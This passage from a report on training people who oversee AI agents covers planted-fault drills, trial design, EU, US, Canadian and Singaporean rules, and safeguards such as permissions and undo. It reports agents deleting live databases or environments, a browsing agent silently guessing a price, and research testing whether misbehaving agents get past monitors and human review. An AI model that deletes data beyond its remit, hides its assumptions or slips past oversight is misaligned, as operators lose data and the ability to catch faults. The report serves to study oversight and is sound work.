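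Drills should be off limits in some live work. Hunter and colleagues would let some doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high, and would never run one in live nuclear command, where even a brief deception is too dangerous. In such settings, operators have to be tested in a training environment, and the results will be less realistic.

Staff may resent unannounced drills. Hunter and colleagues worry that people who could be tricked at any moment will become anxious, distrust sound advice, or switch to AI tools that the employer can't monitor. They recommend debriefing staff after each drill and giving people who fail a warning before any more serious penalty. Unannounced drills are also dangerous because an operator who sees an agent about to wipe a database may assume it is a drill. Operators need a firm rule to treat every fault as real until someone tells them otherwise.

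The results are too imprecise for ranking or punishing individual operators. If a test includes 20 faults and an operator catches half of them, the margin of error on that score is about 22 percentage points. Averages across a whole group can still be useful.

### More discerning, or only more suspicious?

A higher detection rate alone doesn't show whether operators judge better or just reject more. The two measures from signal detection theory can tell these apart. With H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) and caution (c, the criterion in the baggage example) are:

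d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

As before, a higher d′ means better judgement, and a higher c means that the operator needs more evidence before raising the alarm.

Suppose that a course raises the detection rate from 50% to 65% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. Among 10,000 actions, of which 1% are faulty, the results look like this:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
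| Detection rate (H) | 50% | 65% |
| False alarm rate (F) | 5% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| Caution (c) | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Faults caught, out of 100 | 50 | 65 |
| Sound actions stopped, out of 9,900 | 495 | 990 |

Sensitivity barely changed, while caution fell by almost half, so the operators mainly became more suspicious. With their old sensitivity and the new false alarm rate, they would have caught about 64% of the faults, so better judgement accounts for only about one point of the 15-point increase in faults caught.

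The extra suspicion led operators to catch 15 more faults but also to raise 495 more false alarms, or 33 needless stops for each extra catch. If a needless stop takes five minutes, each extra catch takes nearly three hours. That is worthwhile if the fault would have emptied a live database, but not if it was a badly named file. But an employer that wants stricter operators can ask them to be stricter, which costs much less than a course.

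Overall accuracy would be equally misleading, in a different way. In this example it falls from 94.6% to 89.8%, because sound actions are far more common than faulty ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that neither accuracy nor how often people agree with an AI system can show whether they have changed how much evidence they demand. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias may lead people to discount sound AI output too heavily. A trainer paid by the number of faults caught would have an incentive to encourage this.

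In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average. But one model wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when they came with no account of how the assistant had reached them, and 96% when they came with the most detailed account. A test that counted only caught errors would have missed these false rejections. The experiment doesn't show how people behave, but two of its scoring rules would also suit tests of operators.

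The test should record whether the reviewer rejected the work for the right reason. An operator who sends back a migration because its code is untidy has not caught the missing backup. Perfect scores also need a correction, because their z is infinite. The standard correction adds half to the number of catches and one to the number of faults, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. The same rule applies to false alarms.

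The record should also show what operators did, because an operator who doubts a command but approves it anyway still lets the fault through. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall, with 10% false alarms, but rarely changed their own ratings in response.

### A trial with real teams

Hunter and colleagues sketch a randomised trial of their drills with at least 150 medical students. Each student would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour, either without AI, with AI advice, or with AI advice and one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial would be cheap, and comparison with the group without AI would show which questions people answer better alone. But it would only measure the effect of a drill within an hour, in people who know they are taking a test.

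A trial of operator training should use people who already run agents. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments, 20 of which tested novices. Paid participants can be a poor substitute for operators. Stringham and colleagues tried recruiting people online for their lessons on a model's weaknesses. Even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six participants to have understood the task.

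The trial could start with a month in which every operator meets seeded faults, to measure each team's starting performance. The researchers should then randomly assign whole teams to take the course either straight away or after the final test. Assigning whole teams, as in a cluster-randomised trial, matters because trained operators could pass on what they learned to untrained teammates. Promising the comparison teams the course later is fairer to them and makes them easier to recruit. Gan and Gan propose a related design for studying a new checking tool, in which teams receive the tool in random order and a separate draw decides who gets extra training.

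Researchers should give both groups the same planted faults at the same rate, but finding these faults is itself a form of practice. In the laboratory, people got better at finding rare targets just by seeing them more often. Untrained teams that get a steady supply of faults and an explanation after each miss are in effect being trained. The researchers should therefore remove missed faults without comment and save the debriefing for the end. They could also give a few extra teams in each group no planted faults until the final month, to see how much the testing itself had taught the others.

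Some of the faults in the test should be of types the course never mentioned, and the trainers should not see the list of faults. Students who practised with an aid that failed silently were no better at catching its wrong diagnoses, so operators may learn only the examples they are given. The test should also include correct actions that resemble the taught faults, to show whether operators now reject anything that looks like one.

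Researchers should choose their main measure before the trial starts. In the failure-pattern studies, teaching appeared to work or fail depending on whether researchers counted right answers or asked people to predict the model's mistakes. Researchers should also compare the teams as they were randomly assigned, including operators who skipped the course. Leaving those operators out would repeat the flawed comparison between employees who finished their phishing exercises and those who gave up.

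Tests should record lost working time, because operators may lose more time to slower work after the course than to the course itself. If training makes an operator spend five more seconds on each of 2,000 requests a month, that adds up to nearly 17 hours over six months, or about two working days. The record should also include needless stops and the time taken to stop a faulty action, since a correct decision to stop comes too late if the command has already run.

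Operators should take the final test about six months after the course, with no refresher in between, and part of the test should run without the usual automated checks. If the company replaces the agent during the trial, it should do so for both groups at the same time.

This testing takes money and expertise, and Langer and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often it would need repeating after updates or staff changes. Small companies could hardly do it alone, but several employers that use the same agent could share the faults and pool their results.

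### How many operators?

The number depends mainly on how small an improvement the trial has to detect. A standard formula gives the number of operators needed in each group, n:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / [m × (p₂ − p₁)²]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates without and with training, and m is the number of seeded faults each operator is shown. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The symbol ρ is the correlation between one operator's results on different faults. A careful operator tends to catch many of them, so showing 20 faults to one operator provides less information than showing one fault to each of 20 operators.

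Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 385 faults per group if every result were independent. If each operator is tested on 20 faults, and results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, that number must be multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,115 faults, or 56 operators. Detecting a rise from 50% to 56% takes about 157 operators per group. The smaller rise is the more realistic target, since courses and feedback improve clinicians' practice by only six or seven percentage points on average.

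Planting more faults helps less than recruiting more people. With 40 faults per operator, the trial would still need 48 operators per group to detect the ten-point rise, and no number of faults would bring that below 39. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the trial would need 129 operators per group with 20 faults each.

Randomising teams raises all these numbers because teammates tend to resemble each other. Suppose teams have eight operators and the average scores of teammates correlate at 0.05. Each group then needs a further 35% more operators, which brings the total to 76 (about 10 teams) for the ten-point rise and 212 (about 27 teams) for the six-point rise. Nobody has measured either correlation for agent operators, so the first month of the trial would also serve to check these guesses.

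These calculations cover only the detection rate. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, at a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%. With 400 sound cases the standard error falls to 0.16, because false alarms are uncommon and measuring their rate well takes many sound cases. Real work includes many sound actions, but somebody has to verify that they are sound.

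### Do planted faults predict real ones?

Gan and Gan stress that seeded faults measure detection only of the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

Evidence from other fields is moderately encouraging. Airport screeners who caught more fictional threats also caught more real prohibited items in covert tests, although inspectors had planted those items too. In the mammogram study, radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Other studies estimate that real screening misses 20% to 30% of cancers, and *The message matters*, a paper on software that marks suspicious areas in mammograms, gives a range that goes up to 40%. The planted cancers therefore seem to have been about as hard to spot as real ones, but this is partly because Evans and colleagues chose them to cover a range of difficulty.

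Evans and colleagues also used real cancers as their cases, and an employer could similarly replay real mistakes from its agents' logs. Using only mistakes that operators had caught would make the test too easy, because it would leave out everything they missed. Evans and colleagues avoided this by including some cancers that a radiologist had originally read as normal but that were visible in hindsight. An employer should likewise include faults that were discovered only after an operator had approved them. Test cases could also come from research on agents that might misbehave deliberately, where researchers already create attacks to test automated monitors. Gan and Gan suggest using the same attacks to test the people who audit flagged work.

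An employer can also audit for real faults that operators missed, to check whether planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose operators catch 60% of the planted faults and, over the same months, 12 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, there were about 20 real faults and operators missed 8. If a thorough audit instead finds that they missed 30, they caught only 12 of 42, or 29%, and the planted faults were far too easy.

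Even if the same operators do well on both planted and real faults, training could still change performance on the two by different amounts. Operators might learn to recognise the style of planted faults, as screeners can learn to recognise a badly pasted picture of a gun. A single trial usually has too few real faults to settle this. If several companies pooled their audits, they could compare how many real faults trained and untrained teams missed.

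### If the trial finds nothing

A null result would count against the course tested, but how strongly would depend on the size of the trial. Suppose a trial designed to detect a ten-point rise finds no difference. With a margin of error of about seven points either way, the result would make a ten-point gain unlikely but would not rule out a gain of five, which might well be worth having. The larger trial, designed to detect a six-point rise, would have a margin of about four points.

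A test can also miss a real benefit of training if nearly everyone catches the planted faults, if nearly everyone misses them, or if untrained teams learn from them. Even with the same detection rate, two groups may differ in how well they distinguish faulty work from sound work, if the trained operators stopped sound work less often.

If a test finds no benefit from training, an extra session could help show whether the cause is low skill or low effort. Trained and untrained operators would check the same faulty work, with plenty of time and a warning that it may contain faults. If the trained operators still did no better, the course probably hadn't taught them to find those faults. If they did better in the session but not at work, they had learned the skill but their job gave them too little time or reason to use it, so the employer should change the job before paying for another course.

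## Where do laws and companies rely on operator training?

European, American and Canadian rules require organisations to train some of the people who oversee AI, but none requires evidence that the training helps those people catch more faults. The strictest European duty does not start until December 2027. Companies that build agents also rely on users to check what the agents do, but they mostly offer training without requiring it.

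### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, deals with training in three articles. Article 4 covers AI literacy, which is roughly the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. It binds every organisation that supplies an AI system or uses one professionally. Articles 14 and 26 cover human oversight but apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit.

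The Act sets no separate duties for agents, so an organisation's duties depend largely on what it uses its agent for. An employer whose agent shortlists job applicants would come under all three articles. PocketOS, the company that lost its database to a coding agent, would probably have come under only Article 4 if it had been in the EU.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because a warning alone did little to help the students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

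The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent and trained people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Requiring authority and support is valuable because no course can supply them. But the article does not define competence, set a length for the training or require a test. Deployers must monitor how the system performs, but they have no duty to monitor how well the overseers perform. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, so an inspector could in principle look at what the overseers approved.

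### What the EU changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, weakened Article 4 and postponed the other two. The old Article 4 required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The new version requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

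| Provision | Who has the duty | What changed | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | All providers and deployers | Weaker wording from 27 July 2026 | Yes |
| Article 14, design for oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Later start | No |
| Article 26(2), trained overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | Later start | No |

Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

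The European Union explains in the preamble that strict AI literacy duties did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies especially. The European Commission's first version, from November 2025, would have relaxed the duties further by leaving governments to encourage literacy. The final text keeps a duty on companies and requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to meet it.

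The change to Article 4 may make little difference. In its published answers about the old wording, the Commission had already told organisations that they did not have to measure what employees knew and could just keep a record of training. But the old phrase "a sufficient level" described a result, so an authority could have asked whether a company's staff had reached it. The new wording makes that much harder to ask.

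The delay probably matters more, partly because of an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same system sold later. An employer that adopts a recruitment agent in mid-2027 might therefore never have to give it a trained overseer under Article 26, provided the agent's design doesn't change significantly. Agents change so often that few are likely to keep this exemption for long, but companies and regulators may disagree about whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

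Penalties differ as well. A deployer that breaches Article 26 will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Article 4 is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry such fines, so the penalty for neglecting AI literacy mostly depends on national law and may be only a warning. The omnibus created one exception by allowing the AI Office, part of the Commission, to fine companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them. The office's remit includes AI built into very large online platforms.

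### Guidance written for agents

The most widely backed official advice on agents makes only a one-line recommendation on training, "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy", which leaves open who should learn what. The advice is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

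The same guidance relies heavily on people. It recommends that a human approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before an agent takes it, and that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Yet the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that the logs are often too long and repetitive to be much use.

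The agencies also try to limit how much depends on the person approving. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to extend an agent's access gradually as people learn its limitations. Learning on the job is a kind of training, but the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests it is unreliable.

Two of the recommendations come close to testing people. One is to check regularly whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human review. An organisation that did this would learn how often its reviewers let a bad action through, although the aim is to test the agent. The other is to test incident response teams, who deal with the damage after something goes wrong. An operator who approves commands all day would not necessarily take part in either test.

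Singapore's guidance is much more specific. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates people who only interact with an agent, such as customers using a support agent, from employees who use one in their work. It recommends telling both groups what the agent can do and what data it can see, and also training the employees.

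The suggested syllabus teaches employees which tasks not to give agents, how to write instructions, and how agents commonly fail, for instance by inventing facts or repeating the same step after an error. Employees also get refreshers and a way to report wrong actions. IMDA suggests teaching overseers to watch for inconsistent reasoning and outdated policies, and warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

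Singapore's framework also acknowledges that training has limits. It advises organisations to choose overseers who know the subject, because someone who builds software by prompting an agent may not have the engineering knowledge to review the code. It also advises employers to identify the basic skills each job needs and give staff enough practice to keep them, in case the agent becomes unavailable.

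Unusually, the framework recommends auditing the overseers. An organisation could track how often each person rejects or changes an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, then look for outliers. IMDA suggests that a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and a short response time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

These figures are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether operators catch faults. Suppose two operators each review 1,000 actions, of which 10 are faulty. The first rejects exactly the 10 faulty ones. The second rejects 10 at random and catches 0.1 faults on average. Both have a rejection rate of 1%. Looking for unusual individuals also fails when everyone on a team approves everything, because nobody stands out.

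The figures still help managers decide where to look. If somebody approved 300 commands in five minutes, a manager has good reason to ask about it. To learn how many faults that person misses, the organisation would need to plant faults or audit approved work.

### Rules for governments' own AI

The United States and Canada have binding rules for how their own governments use AI. In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued memo M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect the public. One is to adequately train and assess the people who operate the AI, according to a summary by FairNow, which sells AI governance software.

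This is one of the few rules that require more than attendance, because it calls for an "assessment". But the memo does not prescribe a particular test, so an agency could use a ten-question quiz or a month-long test with planted faults.

The memo requires agencies to pause or stop using high-impact AI that falls short of the minimum practices, the National Law Review reports. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance. They can grant waivers but must report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Stopping the system is a better penalty than disciplining an employee because it removes the hazard and gives managers a reason to take training seriously. However, enforcement depends largely on agencies judging their own compliance honestly.

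Canada's rules are older and cover automated systems that make or help make administrative decisions, such as who gets a benefit or permit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to train employees. The training has to cover a system's design, function and implementation well enough for employees to review, explain and oversee its decisions, according to a draft guide, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*

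How much training they need depends on the system's impact, which departments rate from level I to level IV. In the draft guide, level I requires no training and level II requires only documentation. At level III, employees also have to complete courses. Level IV, which covers decisions with very high and often irreversible effects, adds recurring courses and verification that people have completed them.

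The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid its duties by asking an employee to approve whatever the system recommends.

| Rule or guidance | Who needs training | In what | Is competence tested? | Are results measured? | What follows from failure |
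|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Staff and others who use AI for an organisation | AI literacy suited to their background and work | No | No | Mostly up to national law |
| EU, Article 26(2), not yet in force | Overseers of high-risk AI | Not specified | No test specified, though overseers must be competent | Only the system's operation | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
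| Joint cybersecurity guidance | "The organisation" | AI literacy | Only for incident response teams | Indirectly, by testing whether agents can get past human review | Nothing; it is advice |
| Singapore's framework | Employees who use or oversee agents | Uses, instructions, common failures and basic job skills | No test specified | Rejection rates and response times | Nothing; it is voluntary |
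| US memo M-25-21 | People who operate high-impact federal AI | Interpreting its output and managing its risks | Yes, by a method the agency chooses | Only the system's performance | The agency must pause or stop the AI unless it grants a waiver |
| Canada's directive | Federal employees who review or oversee decisions | The system's design, function and implementation | No; level IV checks completion | Not for the training | Measures under general government compliance rules |

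Unlike American rules for reactor operators and airline pilots, none of these instruments requires regular recent practice. An organisation could probably meet most of the training requirements that now apply, apart from those in the American memo, with a course and an attendance list. The list would have some value, since the average course does some good, but a regulator couldn't tell from it whether an organisation had bought a good course or a useless one.

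### What companies ask of operators

Agent developers make users responsible for checking an agent's work. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, for example, has told users that they are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them, but users don't have to pass a course first. Judging by Anthropic's own test with a dangerous command, most users would sometimes fail to follow this instruction. Anthropic has since made automated checks the default, which suggests that it does not want to depend on users following the instruction.

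Developers offer courses in using AI. Anthropic's free *AI Fluency* course, from 2025, teaches people to decide what to delegate, describe what they want, judge the result and take responsibility for it. Those who complete it receive a certificate. Judging the result is the part closest to oversight. In September 2025 OpenAI announced certificates for different levels of AI skill, with a goal of certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. OpenAI could meet that goal without anyone getting better at catching an agent's mistakes.

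Companies that use agents for narrower jobs can give more specific training. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, says in a case study for IMDA that it teaches recruiters where its agents tend to go wrong. An agent may misread an unusual career path, give a less reliable score to a candidate with little work history, or miss how well someone communicates in an interview. The recruiters make the final selection and can override the agent's recommendations.

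This is probably more useful than general advice to be careful. But X0PA's recruiters could apply the lesson too broadly and distrust every score for a candidate with an unusual history, including the correct ones. People in the experiment by Stringham and colleagues also seem to have applied what they learned too broadly. The case study doesn't report how many bad recommendations the recruiters caught, or how many good ones they rejected.

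Tencent relies more on the design of its tool. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or fetch anything from the internet. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that project or command. The agent also explains complicated commands in plain language when it proposes them. In Tencent's example, it tells the user that a long database command would only make a compressed backup and leave the original unchanged.

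Operators can learn some of what a course would teach from an explanation like this, when they need it. If the explanation is accurate, a developer who has never seen that command could still make a sensible decision. Permanent approvals reduce this benefit, because the developer may decide once, perhaps in a hurry, and never see that request again. Tencent partly addresses this by asking for fresh approval when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

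Workday, which makes finance and personnel software, gives users factsheets. Each covers what an agent can do and what it can't, such as making a hiring decision or changing an employee's record. A factsheet is closer to printed educational material than to a course, so the clinical evidence suggests it would change behaviour only slightly. But it costs little and gives users facts they could not work out for themselves.

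### An outage at Amazon

Some companies learn only after an incident what their operators needed to know. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the agent had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and that a 13-hour interruption followed.

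Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the interruption affected one service in one region. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. According to the newspaper, Amazon's new safeguards included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Training relies on each engineer to remember the lesson the next time they set up an agent, whereas compulsory review means a second person has to check the work even if the engineer has forgotten the training. Because Amazon introduced both, a later fall in incidents could not show which of them had helped.

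Amazon's description of the event as "user error" makes training seem the natural remedy. An engineer may well have given the agent more access than they should have. But Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer and ran the system that allowed the mistake, so it could also have called the event a failure of design or management.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects to this reliance on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or that their involvement be meaningful.

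Green reviews research showing that people often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow some bad recommendations and overrule some good ones. If so, an official who reviews each decision provides much less protection than policymakers assume.

The review can then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. A government that could not defend letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial can say that a judge makes the final decision. Adding the judge doesn't change the algorithm's accuracy or bias, but it makes the objection to using the algorithm seem resolved.

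When the system causes harm, blame also shifts down to the official who approved the decision, because that person is easy to identify and appears to have had the power to prevent the harm. The managers who bought the system and the company that built it are further from the event. Training could make this worse, because an employer that has put an operator through a course can argue that the operator knew better, even if the course taught nothing useful.

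Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review that justification and approve or reject the system. An agency that could not show its overseers were able to do the job would have to find another safeguard or do without the algorithm.

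The evidence on agents partly supports Green, because people often approve dangerous commands and miss silent defects. But he was writing mainly about systems that advise on decisions about people, where an official may not learn for months or years, if ever, whether a prediction was right. A developer can run the agent's code and check, for example, whether a refund changes the total. So practice could more plausibly improve oversight of coding agents than of bail decisions.

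### The case for keeping the duty

Defenders of training duties can reply that Green's alternative takes time, while organisations are already using agents. Without a duty, an employer could hand an agent to a new employee who doesn't know what it can delete. A required course would at least teach that employee a few basic rules, such as keeping the live database password out of the agent's reach. Operators can follow such rules even if they can't recognise a subtle fault.

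A legal duty can also shift blame back from operators to their employers. Article 26 will make the deployer responsible for choosing competent overseers and giving them authority and support. If an operator approved a harmful action because they had 400 others to check that day, a regulator could hold the employer responsible for the workload. Without the duty, the employer could more easily blame the incident on one person's carelessness.

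Both parts of this reply depend on what the training duty requires. A poor course can be worse than none if it mainly leads people to reject good work, as the short text that Puppart and Aru tested seems to have done. And if an attendance record is the only evidence of compliance, it will protect the employer more than the operator, because the employer can show that it provided training but the operator can't show that the training was inadequate.

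Regulators could answer much of Green's objection by keeping the training requirement and also requiring evidence that overseers can do the work. The deployer of a high-risk system might have to report how often its trained overseers catch planted faults and how often they raise false alarms. This would be expensive for small companies, the concern that led the EU to weaken Article 4, so it makes more sense for agents used in recruitment or medicine than for agents that tidy up documents.

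Green and his critics would still disagree about what to do when overseers fail such a test. A defender of training would probably let the deployer keep using the agent while improving the course. Green thinks the deployer shouldn't use it until somebody has shown that the oversight works. Of these rules, the American memo is the closest to his position, since it makes an agency stop using AI that falls short of the minimum practices. But an agency can meet the memo's training requirement without showing that its operators catch the AI's mistakes.

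## How much risk can training remove compared with other safeguards?

Training probably removes less risk than limiting what an agent can do or making its actions reversible. It can matter more when operators already catch most faults, or when a safeguard works only if someone sets it up correctly. No published trial appears to have compared training with other safeguards for agents, so these conclusions rest on workplace safety research, experiments with AI advice and some arithmetic.

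### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists rank safeguards largely by how little they depend on people doing the right thing. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from CDC, the US public health agency, lists five levels from most to least effective. The last column applies each level to an agent that works with a database.

| Level | Workplace example | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
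| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Give the agent no access to the live database |
| Substitution | Use plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink | Let the agent work on a copy |
| Engineering controls | Install a barrier or ventilation | Have the software block deletions |
| Administrative controls | Train workers, rotate jobs, ensure rest breaks | Train operators, limit their shifts |
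| Personal protective equipment | Wear gloves or a hard hat | None that is close |

The top three levels of the hierarchy of controls need little human action, while training and protective equipment take continuing effort from workers and supervisors. An approval request is closer to an administrative control than an engineering control. The software holds the agent back until someone answers, but the request protects the database only if the operator reads it.

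The broadest evidence for the ranking comes from *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review of 100 studies. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when nobody at the workplace had to decide whether to use them. The reviewers called this evidence strong, meaning that at least three high-quality studies agreed. They concluded that training alone is not effective.

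That last conclusion goes further than their evidence on teaching, which they rated as insufficient or limited. A shortage of good studies can't show that training fails. Many of the less effective programmes also tried to prevent every kind of injury instead of a specific hazard. More focused training has had some success. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes*, a review of safety education, describes a trial with 204 Indian quarry workers. One group had a single lesson on eye protection, and the other had eleven sessions that included group discussion and individual counselling. Injuries in the second group fell by 12% from their starting level (confidence interval 3% to 21%).

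Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) think the hierarchy is a poor guide for hospitals. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, they classified 42 safety measures that clinical teams in four British hospitals had planned. Thirty-five were administrative, which the hierarchy would class as weak. They object that this category puts a lecture in the same class as a group simulation, and that a safeguard has to fit the hazard. If staff don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment. But they did not assess whether the 42 measures worked, so the study can't show that the hierarchy ranked them wrongly.

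The hierarchy probably suits agents better than hospital wards. Every action an agent takes passes through software, which can block some actions completely, whereas much of a nurse's work depends on conversation and judgement. The point about fit still applies, because software can't block a mistake that nobody has set it up to catch.

### A simple model

The number of faults that get past an operator depends on three things:

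undetected faults = actions × fault rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% are faulty, and the operator catches half of the faulty ones, so 50 get through. If training raises the detection rate from 50% to 56%, 44 get through. If a safeguard halves the fault rate instead, 25 get through, and doing both leaves 22. With the safeguard in place, the trained operator catches only three more faults instead of six, because there are half as many to catch.

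The 6 points are roughly the average gain in clinicians' practice from courses and feedback, so operators' detection rates might rise by more or less. The halved fault rate is an invented figure, with even less evidence behind it. A fairer question is how good a safeguard has to be to beat training:

share of undetected faults removed by training = gain in detection / (1 − starting detection rate)

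Here the training reduces undetected faults by 6/50, or 12%. Any safeguard that cuts the fault rate by more than that prevents more undetected faults, provided that operators stay as alert as before.

The starting detection rate makes a big difference:

| Starting detection rate | Faults that get through | After a 6-point gain | After halving the fault rate | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 84 | 45 | 42 |
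| 50% | 50 | 44 | 25 | 22 |
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

A 6-point gain from training leaves fewer uncaught faults than halving the fault rate once operators already catch more than 88% of faults. But a gain that large is harder to achieve at that level. By the pooled estimate for feedback, a clinician who starts at 90% gains only 3 points. For every 100 faults at the original rate, a 3-point gain would leave 7 uncaught, while halving the fault rate would leave 5.

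A much better training course could also change the result. If the detection rate starts at 50%, training would have to raise it to 75% to match the effect of halving the fault rate. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers improved by 23 points after seeing their own results, though the feedback may not have been the only cause.

People also react to safeguards. If the agent's fault rate is halved, operators will see fewer faults and may pay less attention, as searchers do when targets are rare. But even if they stopped catching faults, 50 would get through, the same number as at the start. The benefit of training is easier to lose, because about 50 faults would get through again if the employer trusted its trained operators enough to give the agent 14% more work.

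The model counts every fault equally, but a badly named file does much less harm than a deleted database. Suppose 5 of the 50 undetected faults destroy data and cost $10,000 each, while the other 45 cost $100 each, for a total of $54,500. If training helps the operator catch 12% of each kind, the total falls to $47,960. If the company instead makes deletions recoverable, so that each destructive fault costs only $500, the total falls to $7,000 without the operator catching any more faults. These costs are invented, but they show why an employer should start with the few actions that could do most of the damage.

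### Permissions, undo and approval requests

No trial appears to have measured how much harm narrow permissions prevent when people use agents. Some of their effect is clear without a trial, since an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if the operator is tired. It is less clear how many faults involve actions that an employer could block without making the agent much less useful. If blocking deletions removes a fifth of all faults, the number that get through falls from 50 to 40, compared with 44 after average training. If it removes only a twentieth, 47.5 get through and training does better.

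Narrow permissions can also fail. PocketOS lost its database partly because an access token allowed more than its founder realised. If a restriction keeps interrupting work, people will look for ways around it. According to the CDC, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, do not make the work harder and cannot be altered by users. Many coding agents do not meet the last condition, because users can switch off permission requests or grant permanent approval.

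Reversible actions protect against mistakes that nobody anticipated, as long as someone notices in time. Railway's change after the PocketOS incident gives customers 48 hours to recover a deleted volume, so an operator who discovers the loss on the third day may be too late. Some kinds of harm can't be undone at all, such as when an agent emails a password to a stranger.

Employers could also have agents ask for approval less often, and only when it matters. This should reduce approval fatigue, but faults outside the remaining requests would go unchecked. Suppose operators then catch 60% of the faults they still see, up from 50%. The remaining requests would have to cover at least 83% of all faults (0.5/0.6) for operators to catch as many as before. Covering fewer could still be worthwhile if the requests included nearly all the dangerous faults.

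Choosing when an agent should interrupt its user is hard. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* studied 12 employees of a large technology company as they used a web-browsing agent that asked for approval before irreversible actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which only half of the affected participants noticed. Guessing a price is not irreversible, so requiring approval only for irreversible actions would not catch it.

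### Better displays and warnings

The same team then designed a display to make such assumptions easier to see. It listed the task's requirements, marked each one as met, unmet or unknown, and linked each to the evidence in the agent's record. Another 12 people each judged eight of the agent's answers, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

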